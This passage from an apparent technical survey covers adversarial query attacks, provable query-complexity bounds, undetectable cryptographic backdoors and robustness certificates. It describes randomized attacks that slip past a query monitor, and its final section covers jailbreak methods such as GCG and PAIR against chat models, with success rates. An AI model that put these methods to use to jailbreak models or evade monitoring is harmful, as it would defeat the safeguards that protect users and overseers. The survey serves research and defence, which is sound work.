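Both sides have a point, because they consider different attackers. Requiring many queries can protect a model for as long as attackers can reach it only through the service. However, a high query count under the standard Square attack isn't enough to establish that protection, so the owner should measure the count with label-only attacks, substitute models and attacks designed for the defence.

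Owners can also combine adversarial training with feature noise. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, a model with both kept 77.8% accuracy under the Square attack, about twice as much as with either alone. If the model's weights leaked, an attacker could remove the noise but would still have to fool an adversarially trained network.

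## Can a model be provably costly to query and still not robust?

Yes, but the known proofs mostly cover artificial tasks, and they count queries differently from experiments. They do establish lower bounds on the number of queries any attacker needs, which the defences in the previous section lack.

The main results come from *Query complexity of adversarial attacks*, by Grzegorz Głuch and Rüdiger Urbanke. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training data. With that data, the attacker could rerun the training and get the model without any queries.

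The attacker makes q queries, sees only labels, and then commits to one attack rule. The rule moves every input x to a point p(x) at most ε away. Its damage is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong after the move. The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker can do half the damage possible with full knowledge, for at least 99% of training sets. For example, if a model's robust accuracy is 40%, an attacker with full knowledge could fool it on 60% of inputs, so the attacker limited to q queries needs a rule that fools it on 30%.

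### Why an unpredictable boundary takes many queries

Training on different data gives different classifiers. Let s be the largest share of these classifiers on which any single fixed rule does enough damage. Theorem 1 states that an attacker who succeeds with probability 1 − κ needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s).

The reason is that q yes-or-no questions have at most 2^q possible sets of answers, so the attacker ends up with one of at most 2^q rules. Each rule works on at most a share s of the classifiers, so together they cover at most 2^q · s, which must be at least 1 − κ. If the best fixed rule works on one classifier in 1,000, the attacker needs about 10 queries. To guarantee that the attacker needs 1,000 queries, the boundary must be so unpredictable that no rule works on more than about one classifier in 2^1000.

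The bound also depends on how much information each answer carries. If a service returns ten class scores of 32 bits each, one answer can carry up to 320 bits. A bound of 320 yes-or-no queries then drops to one query, so the theorem guarantees much less against score-based attacks.

### Two classifiers for the same data

The paper's first example has two parallel line segments of length m, a distance z apart, with one class on each. The training set has about 2m points, so neighbours on a segment are about one unit apart. The attacker may move a point by z/10.

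A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. It makes mistakes where the training points happen to leave a long gap. A point that moves z/10 straight towards the other segment is then 0.9z from that segment. The classifier gets this point wrong only if the nearest training examples of the correct class are more than 0.9z away, which requires a gap of at least 2√(0.81 − 0.01) · z, or about 1.79z. With z = 3, about one gap in 200 is long enough.

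The gaps fall independently along the segments, so an attacker who finds one learns nothing about the others. The number of queries grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set, provided z isn't too small (Theorem 2).

However, Theorem 2 requires the attacker to do nearly all the possible damage instead of half. A calculation for z = 3 and long segments shows that an attacker who makes no queries and moves every point straight towards the other segment fools the classifier on about 0.4% of points. An attacker with full knowledge would fool it on less than 0.6%. The attacker without queries therefore does at least two thirds of the possible damage, so the query complexity is zero under the half-damage definition. Queries help only with the remaining points, which the attacker has to move diagonally towards a gap.

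An attacker can recover a straight line fitted to the same data with 20 queries, however large the training set is. The attacker runs one binary search between the segments at each end, and the two points found determine the line. Each search takes 10 queries to locate its point to within a thousandth of z.

A support vector machine picks the line farthest from both classes, which runs about midway between the segments. Changes of z/10 are too small to move a point across that line, so an attack can't do any damage. Głuch and Urbanke note that the query complexity is zero in this case too. A low query complexity can therefore mean either that a model is easy to attack or that no attack can succeed.

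### An accurate network on two spheres

The second example uses a task from Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere a point is on. One of their networks squares its internal values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

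where z is a rotated version of the input. The network is perfect if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10^−20. A random point has roughly equal components in all directions, so the wrong values average out. An attacker can instead move a point towards the directions with the worst values.

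*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* reports that this network is fooled on half its inputs at ε ≈ 0.18. In Gilmer and colleagues' paper, 0.18 is the average distance to the nearest error for a different, more conventional network, which made no mistakes on 20 million random points. Gilmer and colleagues also searched only for errors on the same sphere as the original point. An attacker who can leave the sphere needs no queries at this budget, because moving every point 0.18 straight towards the other sphere takes it past the middle of the 0.3 gap. If the network's boundary is an ellipsoid, this fools it on at least half the points.

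Gilmer and colleagues also proved that a low error rate doesn't guarantee a large distance. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to an error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.41 at 10^−20. Even an enormous gain in accuracy can therefore only quadruple the limit.

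To find out how many queries it takes to fool such a network, Głuch and Urbanke study a simplified case with an error rate of 1%, where all the errors lie in a single cap (the part of a sphere cut off by a plane) that faces a random direction. With a budget of about 0.10, an attacker who knows the direction can move half the sphere into the cap. They prove that doing nearly this much damage takes a number of queries at least proportional to the dimension d.

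They also describe an attack that does half the damage with a number of queries proportional to the dimension d. The attacker queries random points, averages the ones the model gets wrong to estimate which way the cap faces, and moves every input in that direction. In 500 dimensions, about 70 wrong answers bring the estimate within 45° of the true direction, which is close enough to do half the damage. At a 1% error rate, collecting that many wrong answers takes about 7,000 queries on the sphere with the cap.

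Nobody has proved the conjecture that the result for one cap extends to a real network. The network's errors look more complicated than a cap, so they should be at least as hard to find. The table shows the status of each result.

| Classifier or model of its errors | Number of queries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, two segments | At least proportional to the training set | Proved for nearly full damage |
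| Fitted line, two segments | Independent of the training set | Informal argument |
| One random cap | At least proportional to d | Proved for nearly full damage |
| One random cap | At most proportional to d | Proved for half the damage |
| k independent caps | At least proportional to d | Depends on a conjecture |
| k caps in related positions | At least proportional to d/k | Depends on a conjecture |
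| Quadratic network, 1% error | At least proportional to d | Conjecture |
| Quadratic network | At most about d² | Informal argument |

### Does higher accuracy raise the bound?

Theorem 4 gives a lower bound that grows as the model makes fewer errors. Let δ be the error rate and η the share of inputs that an attacker with full knowledge could fool the model on. Let C be a number such that every point within the attacker's reach has at most a Cδ chance of being misclassified, across random training sets. Then

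query complexity ≥ log₂(η / 3Cδ).

The proof starts with an attacker who makes no queries. Any fixed rule sends each input to a point with at most a Cδ chance of error, so its average damage over training sets is at most Cδ. The damage can therefore reach η/2 on at most a fraction 2Cδ/η of training sets, since otherwise the average would exceed Cδ. Theorem 1 converts this fraction into a number of queries, and the 3 in the formula allows for a few unusual training sets.

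With η = ½ and C = 1, the bound is about 4 queries at an error rate of 1%, 17 at one in a million and 64 at 10^−20. Each halving of the error rate adds one query. The result is interesting because accuracy and robustness often conflict in practice, but 64 queries is very few. *DeltaBound Attack* (2022), which presents a label-only attack for small query budgets, sets its "low" budget at about 1,000.

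The bound also depends heavily on C. If the attacker must stay on the spheres, symmetry makes every point on a sphere equally likely to be wrong, so C is close to 1. If the attacker can leave them, C may be very large. Suppose the α values average 0.8, near the middle of the permitted range, and the error rate on the inner sphere is 10^−20. By the normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use, moving points outward by 0.1 raises the error rate to roughly 10%. That makes C about 10^19, and the bound falls below one query. Głuch and Urbanke assume that C is constant here and consider this consistent with the experiments, but the calculation suggests otherwise.

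Ordinary image classifiers probably violate the assumption too. Separately trained networks often make the same mistakes on the same altered image, which is why substitute-based attacks such as BASES can succeed with few queries. When a change made to fool one network is likely to fool another, Cδ is large and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

### Adding secret randomness

A designer can also make the boundary less predictable on purpose. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) describes a defence that works with any accurate classifier. The defence divides the input space into random cells, each narrower than the distance between the classes. Every input in a cell gets the label that the original classifier gives to most of the data there. This at most doubles the error rate if the classes are well separated.

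The label can change only at the wall of a cell, so an attacker who can't see the walls has to guess where they are. Two inputs at distance t get different labels with a probability of at most about t√d divided by the distance between the classes. Theorem 3 in the later paper restates this as a lower bound on query complexity:

queries ≥ constant × (distance between classes) / (ε√d).

Unlike the noise defences described earlier, this one has a proof that covers every classifier and every attack, but it protects only against tiny changes. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, √d is about 55, so if the constant is 1, a guarantee of 100 queries holds only for changes smaller than about 1/5,500 of the distance between the classes.

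Głuch and Urbanke's 2019 paper also gives a guarantee against an attacker who knows the cells, but the size of change it tolerates shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, if the cells are secret and redrawn after every query, the guarantee covers changes about 55 times as large, ignoring constants. Keeping the same cells for k queries divides this advantage by k, so it disappears after about 55 queries. The method would also need to run much faster to be practical in high dimensions.

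### One attack rule or one picture at a time?

Experiments measure how many queries it takes to fool a model on each picture separately. Query complexity is the total number of queries an attacker needs to find a single rule for attacking every possible input, which the attacker must then apply without further queries. Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that counting the queries needed to attack a given input is a valid alternative. Either count can be higher than the other.

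In the example with one cap, the attacker needs about 7,000 queries to find the cap and none after that. Over 1,000 inputs, that averages about 7 queries each. An experiment that attacked each input from scratch would report far more queries per input because it would repeat the search every time.

For nearest neighbour, the theoretical figure is the number of queries needed to find all the gaps, which is proportional to the size of the training set. But an attacker who wants to fool the model on one particular point only has to check a small disc around it, and a few dozen well-placed queries should usually be enough. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to a million points, while keeping the same spacing between them, would raise the theoretical figure without making any single point harder to attack.

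*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) bounds the number of queries needed to attack a single input. It considers two-class classifiers in which one class forms a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. The attacker wants a change that fools the classifier and is within a chosen factor of the smallest one that would. In the worst case, the attacker needs at least as many queries as the input has dimensions, or as many as a binary search needs, whichever is larger. For a classifier of this kind with CIFAR-10-sized inputs, the bound is at least 3,072 queries per image.

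The proof constructs two classifiers that give the same answers to every query so far but share no near-smallest change, so the attacker can't know which change to choose. A related paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), points out that finding one good change need not take exponentially many queries, even though reconstructing the whole boundary can. These results fit the earlier flat-boundary calculation, in which the query count also grows in proportion to the dimension. An attacker with a large perturbation budget doesn't need a near-smallest change, so they can use far fewer queries.

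### Requiring a perfect attacker

Hassan Ashtiani, Vinayak Pathak and Ruth Urner give a different definition in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*. They call an attacker perfect if, given n inputs, it finds an adversarial example for every input that has one. A perfect attacker is efficient if the number of queries it makes grows only in proportion to n. This definition is closer to what experiments measure because it allows a fixed number of queries per input, but no practical attack is perfect.

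A perfect attacker can need infinitely many queries even against a very simple classifier. One example is a classifier with a straight-line boundary in two dimensions. With an L1 budget, the permitted changes form a diamond. If the line cuts the diamond, it separates at least one corner from the centre, so querying the centre and the four corners shows whether any permitted change fools the model. With an L2 budget, the permitted changes form a disc, and the line can cut off a sliver that contains none of the queried points. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner prove that no finite number of queries is enough to measure robustness to any desired accuracy in this case, which also rules out a perfect attacker with a finite query limit.

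If the test may be slightly inexact, finitely many queries are enough. For a tolerance of 1% in the radius, the corners of a 23-sided polygon around the disc suffice. The test needs infinitely many queries only when it must be exact, and this is little evidence of how secure the line is, since two binary searches could still recover it almost exactly.

Their main theorem gives three conditions under which robustly training a class of models needs few examples. A perfect, efficient attacker that queries only points within the perturbation budget must exist for the class, the class must contain a perfectly accurate and robust model, and it must meet a technical condition on how far its training data can be compressed. The proof adds the attacker's queries to the training data. If a model labels all those points correctly, the attacker has no adversarial examples to find.

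The theorem also implies that if robust training needs very many examples, finding every adversarial example must take many queries. That could protect models that aren't robust, but it doesn't rule out an attack that finds 90% of the adversarial examples with few queries, which would be enough for most attackers.

### Hiding adversarial examples with cryptography

The clearest example of a model that is hard to attack but not robust comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a dishonest trainer adds a hidden check to a classifier. The classifier changes its answer if small details of the input contain a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The key holder can add a signature to any input by altering it slightly.

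Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, even with access to the weights. If the original classifier was robust, every input to the altered one has an adversarial example, but no efficient attack can find one. True robust accuracy is therefore zero, but the model would appear robust under both practical query attacks and white-box attacks.

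This proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. It also limits the attacker's computing power, whereas the attacker in *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* has unlimited computing power but few queries. And it hides only the planted adversarial examples. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the 2022 paper didn't analyse whether attackers without the key could find other adversarial examples that work as well or better. If the original classifier is an ordinary image network, they probably can, since the usual attacks would still work.

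## What does a robustness certificate imply about query cost?

No attack within a certificate's radius can succeed, however many queries the attacker makes. The certificate guarantees nothing outside that radius, although the model may still take many queries to fool there. How well a certificate predicts the number of queries needed depends on how close its radius is to the true distance to the decision boundary, which varies with the method of proof.

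### Bounds carried through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the range each input value can take within the perturbation budget, then calculates the range of values each layer can produce. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. If y is the correct class's lead over a wrong class, no permitted change can make that lead negative.

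The ranges are often too wide because the method treats related values as if they could vary independently. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Then (x₁ + x₂) − x₁ also lies between −1 and 1, because it equals x₂. IBP subtracts the range of x₁ from the range of the sum and gets −3 to 3. This slack grows quickly with depth, so a proof can fail on an input that has no adversarial example. Exact methods avoid the slack by splitting the problem into cases, but their running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

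Researchers therefore train networks so that the bounds stay tight. IBP training minimizes the worst loss that the bounds allow, and MTL-IBP mixes that loss with the loss from PGD adversarial training. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer design in several ways on CIFAR-10 and measured both certified accuracy and accuracy under strong white-box attacks:

| Training | L∞ budget | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | White-box accuracy |
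|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

For the IBP network at 2/255, the lower bound on robust accuracy from the proof and the upper bound from the attack differ by only 0.11 percentage points. An attacker with unlimited queries could fool the network on at most 17.0% of the images it classifies correctly, and the white-box attack fools it on 16.9%.

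The PGD-trained network has almost no certified accuracy, because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image. But the white-box attack fooled that network on only 18.3% of the images it classified correctly, nearly the same share as for the IBP network. The lack of a certificate therefore does not show that a model is easy to fool, by queries or otherwise.

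Mao and colleagues also found that networks trained for certification have a less fragmented loss surface. This might make their remaining adversarial examples easier to find with queries, but the benchmark doesn't measure query counts. In Dong and colleagues' older tests, the certified model, Convex, was about as accurate under the best query attack as under the white-box attack.

The best training method also depends on how much ordinary accuracy the owner will give up for certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares methods across the full range of this trade-off. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP and SABR gave the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. SABR applies IBP only to a small box around an adversarial example.

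### A vote over noisy copies

Bound propagation is too slow for large networks, so certificates for ImageNet models usually come from randomized smoothing. The owner takes any base classifier f, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of the input, and returns the label that f gives most often. Let p be the probability that f gives this label to a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an L2 size below

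R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and the base classifier f gives A to a share p of the noisy copies of x. An attacker who moves x also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The proof considers the worst case, which is the classifier that gives A to the smallest share of the moved cloud among all those that give A to a share p of the original cloud.

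By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, it is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. To put a share p of the cloud on the A side, that boundary has to lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attacker moves a distance t towards it, the share labelled A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ).

This stays above one half as long as t is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base classifier does at least as well, so the radius holds for all of them. With σ = 0.25, a label that wins 80% of the votes has a certified radius of 0.21, and one that wins 99% has a radius of 0.58.

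The probability p alone cannot certify a larger radius, because the base classifier might have a flat boundary, in which case the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Otherwise the true distance can be far greater. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that gives the same label with probability 0.75 at every input. No number of queries could find an input that changes its majority vote, yet with σ = 0.25 its certified radius is only 0.17. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius by also assuming a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change.

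### How the number of votes limits the radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so a tester counts the votes of n noisy copies and uses a lower confidence limit for p. Suppose all n votes agree and the tester accepts an error rate of α. The limit is then α^(1/n), because a label with any smaller p would win all n votes with a probability below α. For σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, this gives:

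| Votes, all in agreement | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

At a fixed noise level, a thousand times as many votes increase the largest possible certified radius only 2.5-fold. Even a model that gives every input the same label can't exceed the maximum radius for a given number of votes. With 100,000 votes, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 validation pictures takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

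More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the pictures harder to recognize. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 with a model that had 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified 12% with a model that had 44% ordinary accuracy.

These radii are small compared with the perturbation budgets in most query experiments. An L2 radius of R covers every L∞ change up to R/√d, where d is the number of input values. For an ImageNet picture, the best certificate at σ = 0.25 has a radius of 0.95, which covers changes of up to about 0.6 in each colour value on the 0–255 scale. Djilani and colleagues' attacks could change each value by up to 4, so even that certificate would have implied nothing about the number of queries in their tests.

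### What the radius rules out

A certificate means that no number of queries can fool the model within the certified radius, with two qualifications when the proof comes from smoothing. First, each certificate has a chance of up to α of being wrong, so at α = 0.001, about ten in 10,000 could be invalid.

Second, the proof covers an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, while a real service might use 100. Cohen and colleagues' prediction method abstains when the vote is close. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the service abstain much more often by moving a picture almost to the edge of its certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied. Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on how much a refusal harms the owner.

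The method limits the chance of returning a label other than the ideal one to α per query, but an attacker can try again. With α at 0.1%, if every answer had the full α chance of being wrong, an attacker who submitted the same picture 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

Beyond the certified radius R, the earlier flat-boundary formula gives a rough minimum number of queries for a label-only attacker who estimates the direction from random probes. The true boundary distance is greater than R, so using R in its place understates the number of queries. But an attacker with a good substitute model might find an adversarial example with a single query, and a certificate can't exclude that.

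### Query attacks on a smoothed ResNet-50

*Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested smoothing as a practical defence by attacking a smoothed ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet pictures. It used three decision-based attacks, HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS, with up to 2,000 queries per picture. The changes these attacks found were at least 30 times as large as the certified radius.

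The settings that enlarged the certificate didn't make the attacks harder. Raising σ from 0.05 to 0.15 increased the loss of ordinary accuracy from 3% to 12% but added little resistance. Retraining the network on noisy images allowed σ = 0.25 with a similar loss of accuracy and larger certificates. But the retrained network was only as resistant as the original network with σ = 0.15, and under RayS it did worse than a ResNet-50 with no smoothing.

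All three attacks did worse when the service used fewer votes, but fewer votes also certify a smaller radius. An owner doesn't necessarily have to choose between resisting attacks and certifying a larger radius, because certifying a picture and answering a query are separate steps. The owner could certify a set of test pictures once with 100,000 votes and then answer queries with 100. The noise level σ is harder to choose, because the certificate applies only to the σ that the service uses.

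#### How smoothing moves the boundary

Smoothing can move the decision boundary farther from the input or closer to it. If the wrong class bulges towards the input, most noisy copies of a point on the base classifier's boundary miss the bulge and get the correct label, so the smoothed boundary lies farther from the input. If the wrong class curves around the input, most noisy copies of such a point land in the wrong class, so the smoothed boundary lies closer.

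Even very slight curvature is enough for smoothing to move the boundary, because the noise has a length of about σ√d, or 97 for an ImageNet image with σ = 0.25. Over that distance, a boundary with a radius of curvature ρ in every direction bends away by about σ²d / (2ρ). Smoothing therefore moves the boundary by about σ even when ρ is 75,000σ and the boundary looks almost flat.

Maho and colleagues show a larger shift on one image. They used a white-box attack to find an adversarial example on the ordinary network's boundary, then continued in the same direction. The smoothed model's vote changed only after a further distance of about 4.0. The smoothed model's nearest boundary may lie in another direction, so the distance to the nearest boundary may have grown by less.

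#### Why few votes upset the halving search

All three attacks use binary search to locate the boundary, which works only if the model labels each midpoint reliably. Suppose the search reaches a point where 45% of noisy copies get the wrong label. A majority vote over all possible noisy copies would be correct, but a vote over 11 copies is wrong 37% of the time. The error rate falls to 16% with 101 copies and to less than 0.1% with 1,001.

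One misleading answer sends the search into the wrong half of the line, so it ends some distance from the boundary. This affects HopSkipJump most, because it then sends its probes from the wrong place. Maho and colleagues found that it sometimes crashed because every probe got the same label. SurFree also relies on a smooth boundary. RayS was affected least, since it can still find a useful direction after an inaccurate search.

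Answering with few votes therefore works much like the noise defences described earlier, and an attacker can overcome much of its effect in the same ways, such as by repeating queries.

### How much of the gap comes from the attack?

A 30-fold gap between certificate and attack could mean that the certificate is far too conservative or that the attack stopped far from the nearest boundary. White-box attacks on smoothed models suggest that the second explains more of the gap. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked smoothed ResNet-18s with PGD and with a new method that uses the certificates. The table gives the new method's result first and PGD's second.

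| Dataset and σ | Success rate | Median L2 change | Excess over certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91%, 92% | 0.83, 0.92 | 56%, 72% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96%, 99% | 1.26, 1.46 | 56%, 77% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63%, 82% | 1.14, 2.05 | 127%, 211% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52%, 91% | 1.43, 3.42 | 157%, 188% |

On ImageNet, the new method's median successful change was 2.3 to 2.6 times the certified radius, compared with 30 times in Maho and colleagues' experiments. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the networks and noise levels differ and the medians leave out pictures on which the attack failed. But an unfinished search alone can produce a gap of about 30 times. On an ordinary ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median distance was about 70 times DeepFool's after 1,000 queries and still 19 times after 5,000.

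The white-box results on CIFAR-10 also show that a certificate can usefully predict the number of queries, though two models with the same certificate could differ almost fivefold. The boundary typically lies between R and 1.56R, so at a budget of 2R, the flat-boundary formula gives between 1,600 and 7,500 label probes.

The gap between a model's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack is easy to misread, as a recent test outside image classification shows. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) smooths a system that detects hostile network traffic. The system's accuracy under attack was up to 30 percentage points above its certified accuracy. The paper attributes this gap to using only 200 votes, but three differences between the two measurements could each account for part of it: the attack ran on a substitute model, it limited changes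 in L∞ while the certificate used L2, and the accuracy under attack left out inputs that the detector already got wrong.

### Certificates that help the attacker

The new attack in *Et Tu Certifications* uses certificates in two stages. The attacker first follows the gradient to narrow the gap between the top two labels' vote shares. Each step goes just beyond the current certified radius, since any shorter step would leave the label unchanged. Once the label changes, the attacker uses the adversarial example's certificate, which gives the distance the example can move back towards the original picture while keeping its wrong label. The attacker moves it nearly that far and repeats.

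On CIFAR-10, where the two success rates are close, the new attack produced changes 10 to 14% smaller than PGD's. The improvement looks much larger on ImageNet, but the new attack failed on many images where PGD succeeded. If those were the harder ones, leaving them out lowers the new attack's median change size. Cullen and colleagues also beat PGD on a small MNIST network with IBP certificates, though they didn't fully tune either attack.

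The attack needs gradients, so it isn't a query attack. But a published certificate would help a query attacker too. The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) increases with the winning label's share of the votes, so a service that returns the radius effectively returns a score. As in the flat-boundary case, scores can greatly reduce the number of queries. Cullen and colleagues therefore advise services to return only the label and keep the certificates and vote shares secret.

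In their later position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate can't measure the effort an attack requires, because attackers can exploit it. This goes too far, since publishing certificates may make every input easier to attack while inputs with larger radii remain harder than the rest. They also call the size of the certified region "a reliable proxy" for the attacker's effort elsewhere in the paper. Their stronger point is that a certificate applies to whatever label the model gives, so if an attacker has already altered the picture, the service may certify the wrong label.

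### Certified attacks

An attacker can also turn the smoothing proof around. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, look for a whole cloud of noisy pictures that the model mostly gets wrong. The attacker picks a centre, queries many noisy copies of it and calculates a lower confidence limit q for the share that the model misclassifies. If the goal is a share of at least s, the attacker can move the centre a distance of up to

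σ(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(s))

towards the original picture without any new queries, and the proof guarantees that the share stays above s. The attacker then queries the new cloud and repeats. At the end, the attacker can draw as many new adversarial examples from the cloud as needed, each with a known minimum chance of success.

The noise also helps the attack evade query monitoring. The *Blacklight* monitor looks for similar pictures, but these queries differ in every pixel. In Hong and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it detected nearly all the other attacks but none of theirs. One version of their attack reduced the model's accuracy to 1.4% with an average of 148 queries per picture. These results weaken the earlier case for monitoring as a strong deterrent, although the changes to the pictures were fairly large, with an average L2 size of 13.7.

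Hong and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on noisy images, as smoothing requires. They used noise with σ = 0.25 and aimed to have at least 90% of each cloud misclassified.

| Noise in training | Rounds of queries | Pictures with a guaranteed attack | L2 distance to the cloud's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.35 | 91.21% | 2.34 |
| 0.12 | 23.93 | 88.40% | 6.72 |
| 0.25 | 33.93 | 87.20% | 11.84 |
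| 0.50 | 29.57 | 90.60% | 10.12 |

Training the model with noise of 0.25 barely changed the attack's success rate, because the attack had no fixed budget. It did increase the distance between the original and altered pictures fivefold and more than double the number of rounds. At 1,000 queries per round, the attacker needed about 34,000 queries per picture instead of 14,000.

Hong and colleagues conclude from the 87.20% that smoothing with σ = 0.25 could certify at most 12.80% of pictures. That limit applies only at radii as large as the changes they made. The centres lay 11.84 from the original pictures on average, more than 12 times the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify at this noise level. An attack at that distance can succeed on a picture with a valid certificate.

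## Does the relation hold for language models?

The relation partly holds for language models, but the evidence is thin. Few studies have tested the same models with both white-box and query-only attacks. In the most direct comparison, the white-box attack did no better than the best query attack on any model, so its results overstated the robustness of most of them. Training a text classifier against a strong white-box attack also makes it harder to fool with queries, as it does for image classifiers. Safety training can make a chat model more robust to one kind of attack and less robust to the other.

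### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Some language models are classifiers, such as spam filters, and most of the earlier definitions still apply to them. With a chat model, the attacker usually wants a jailbreak, which is an answer to a harmful request that the model has learned to refuse.

The perturbation budget doesn't work well for text, because no small distance guarantees that a text keeps its meaning. Changing every colour value in a picture by 8/255 leaves it looking the same, but adding the word "not" can reverse what a sentence means, while adding a whole paragraph may leave the meaning of a request unchanged. Most jailbreak tests set no distance limit and instead report how often the attack succeeds within a given number of attempts or amount of computation.

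Success is also harder to recognize, because it depends on what the reply says. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns that these judges can be fooled too. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave different verdicts on the same reply when the request was described to them differently.

A model can also seem safe because it doesn't understand a request. In the same study, Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests, but to only 24.8% on average under 16 query-only attacks. It often failed to understand the requests once the attacks had disguised them. Unlike an image classifier, which loses accuracy when it can't recognize a picture, a chat model gets a better safety score when it can't understand a harmful request.

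### Why gradients help less with text

A language model represents each token as a point in space. The gradient describes how the loss would change if that point moved slightly, but an attacker can only replace one token with another, which is usually a long jump. Suppose the attacker wants to lower the loss, which has a slope of −1 towards the new token and a second derivative of 4. For a jump of length 1, the gradient predicts a change of −1, but the quadratic approximation gives −1 + 4/2 = +1, so the replacement makes the attack worse. The gradient can therefore be wrong about a replacement even without gradient masking.

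Attackers therefore have to try many replacements and keep the best, and this search makes up most of the work in a standard gradient attack called GCG. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 500 steps with 512 model runs each, or 256,000 runs, to produce a string of 20 tokens.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared their search with and without gradients on Llama-3-8B protected by a filter, using 50 harmful requests and three random seeds. The search succeeded on 88.0% of requests without gradients and 42.7% with them. Success rates with gradients ranged from 4% to 82% across seeds, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the rate without gradients never fell below 86%.

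Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, and achieved success rates above 90% on most of them. They call current gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend the other methods. On one defence, though, gradients succeeded on 96% of requests, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. On a selected set of tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers collectively succeeded every time. The researchers chose attacks to suit each defence and deliberately didn't measure how much effort the attacks took, so their results can't show whether the defences that took more queries to break were also stronger in white-box tests.

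Anyone with a language model's weights can also run query attacks on it, so a gradient attack's low success rate is, by itself, weak evidence that the model is robust.

### The same chat models with and without the weights

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Risk Under Pressure*. They tested nine open-weight models on 200 harmful requests, with at most ten steps per request. One attack was GCG, and the other two, PAIR and JailBroken, used only queries. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request, while JailBroken applies fixed templates. The table gives success rates. Tulu 3's developers released a version after each of three training stages, and SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

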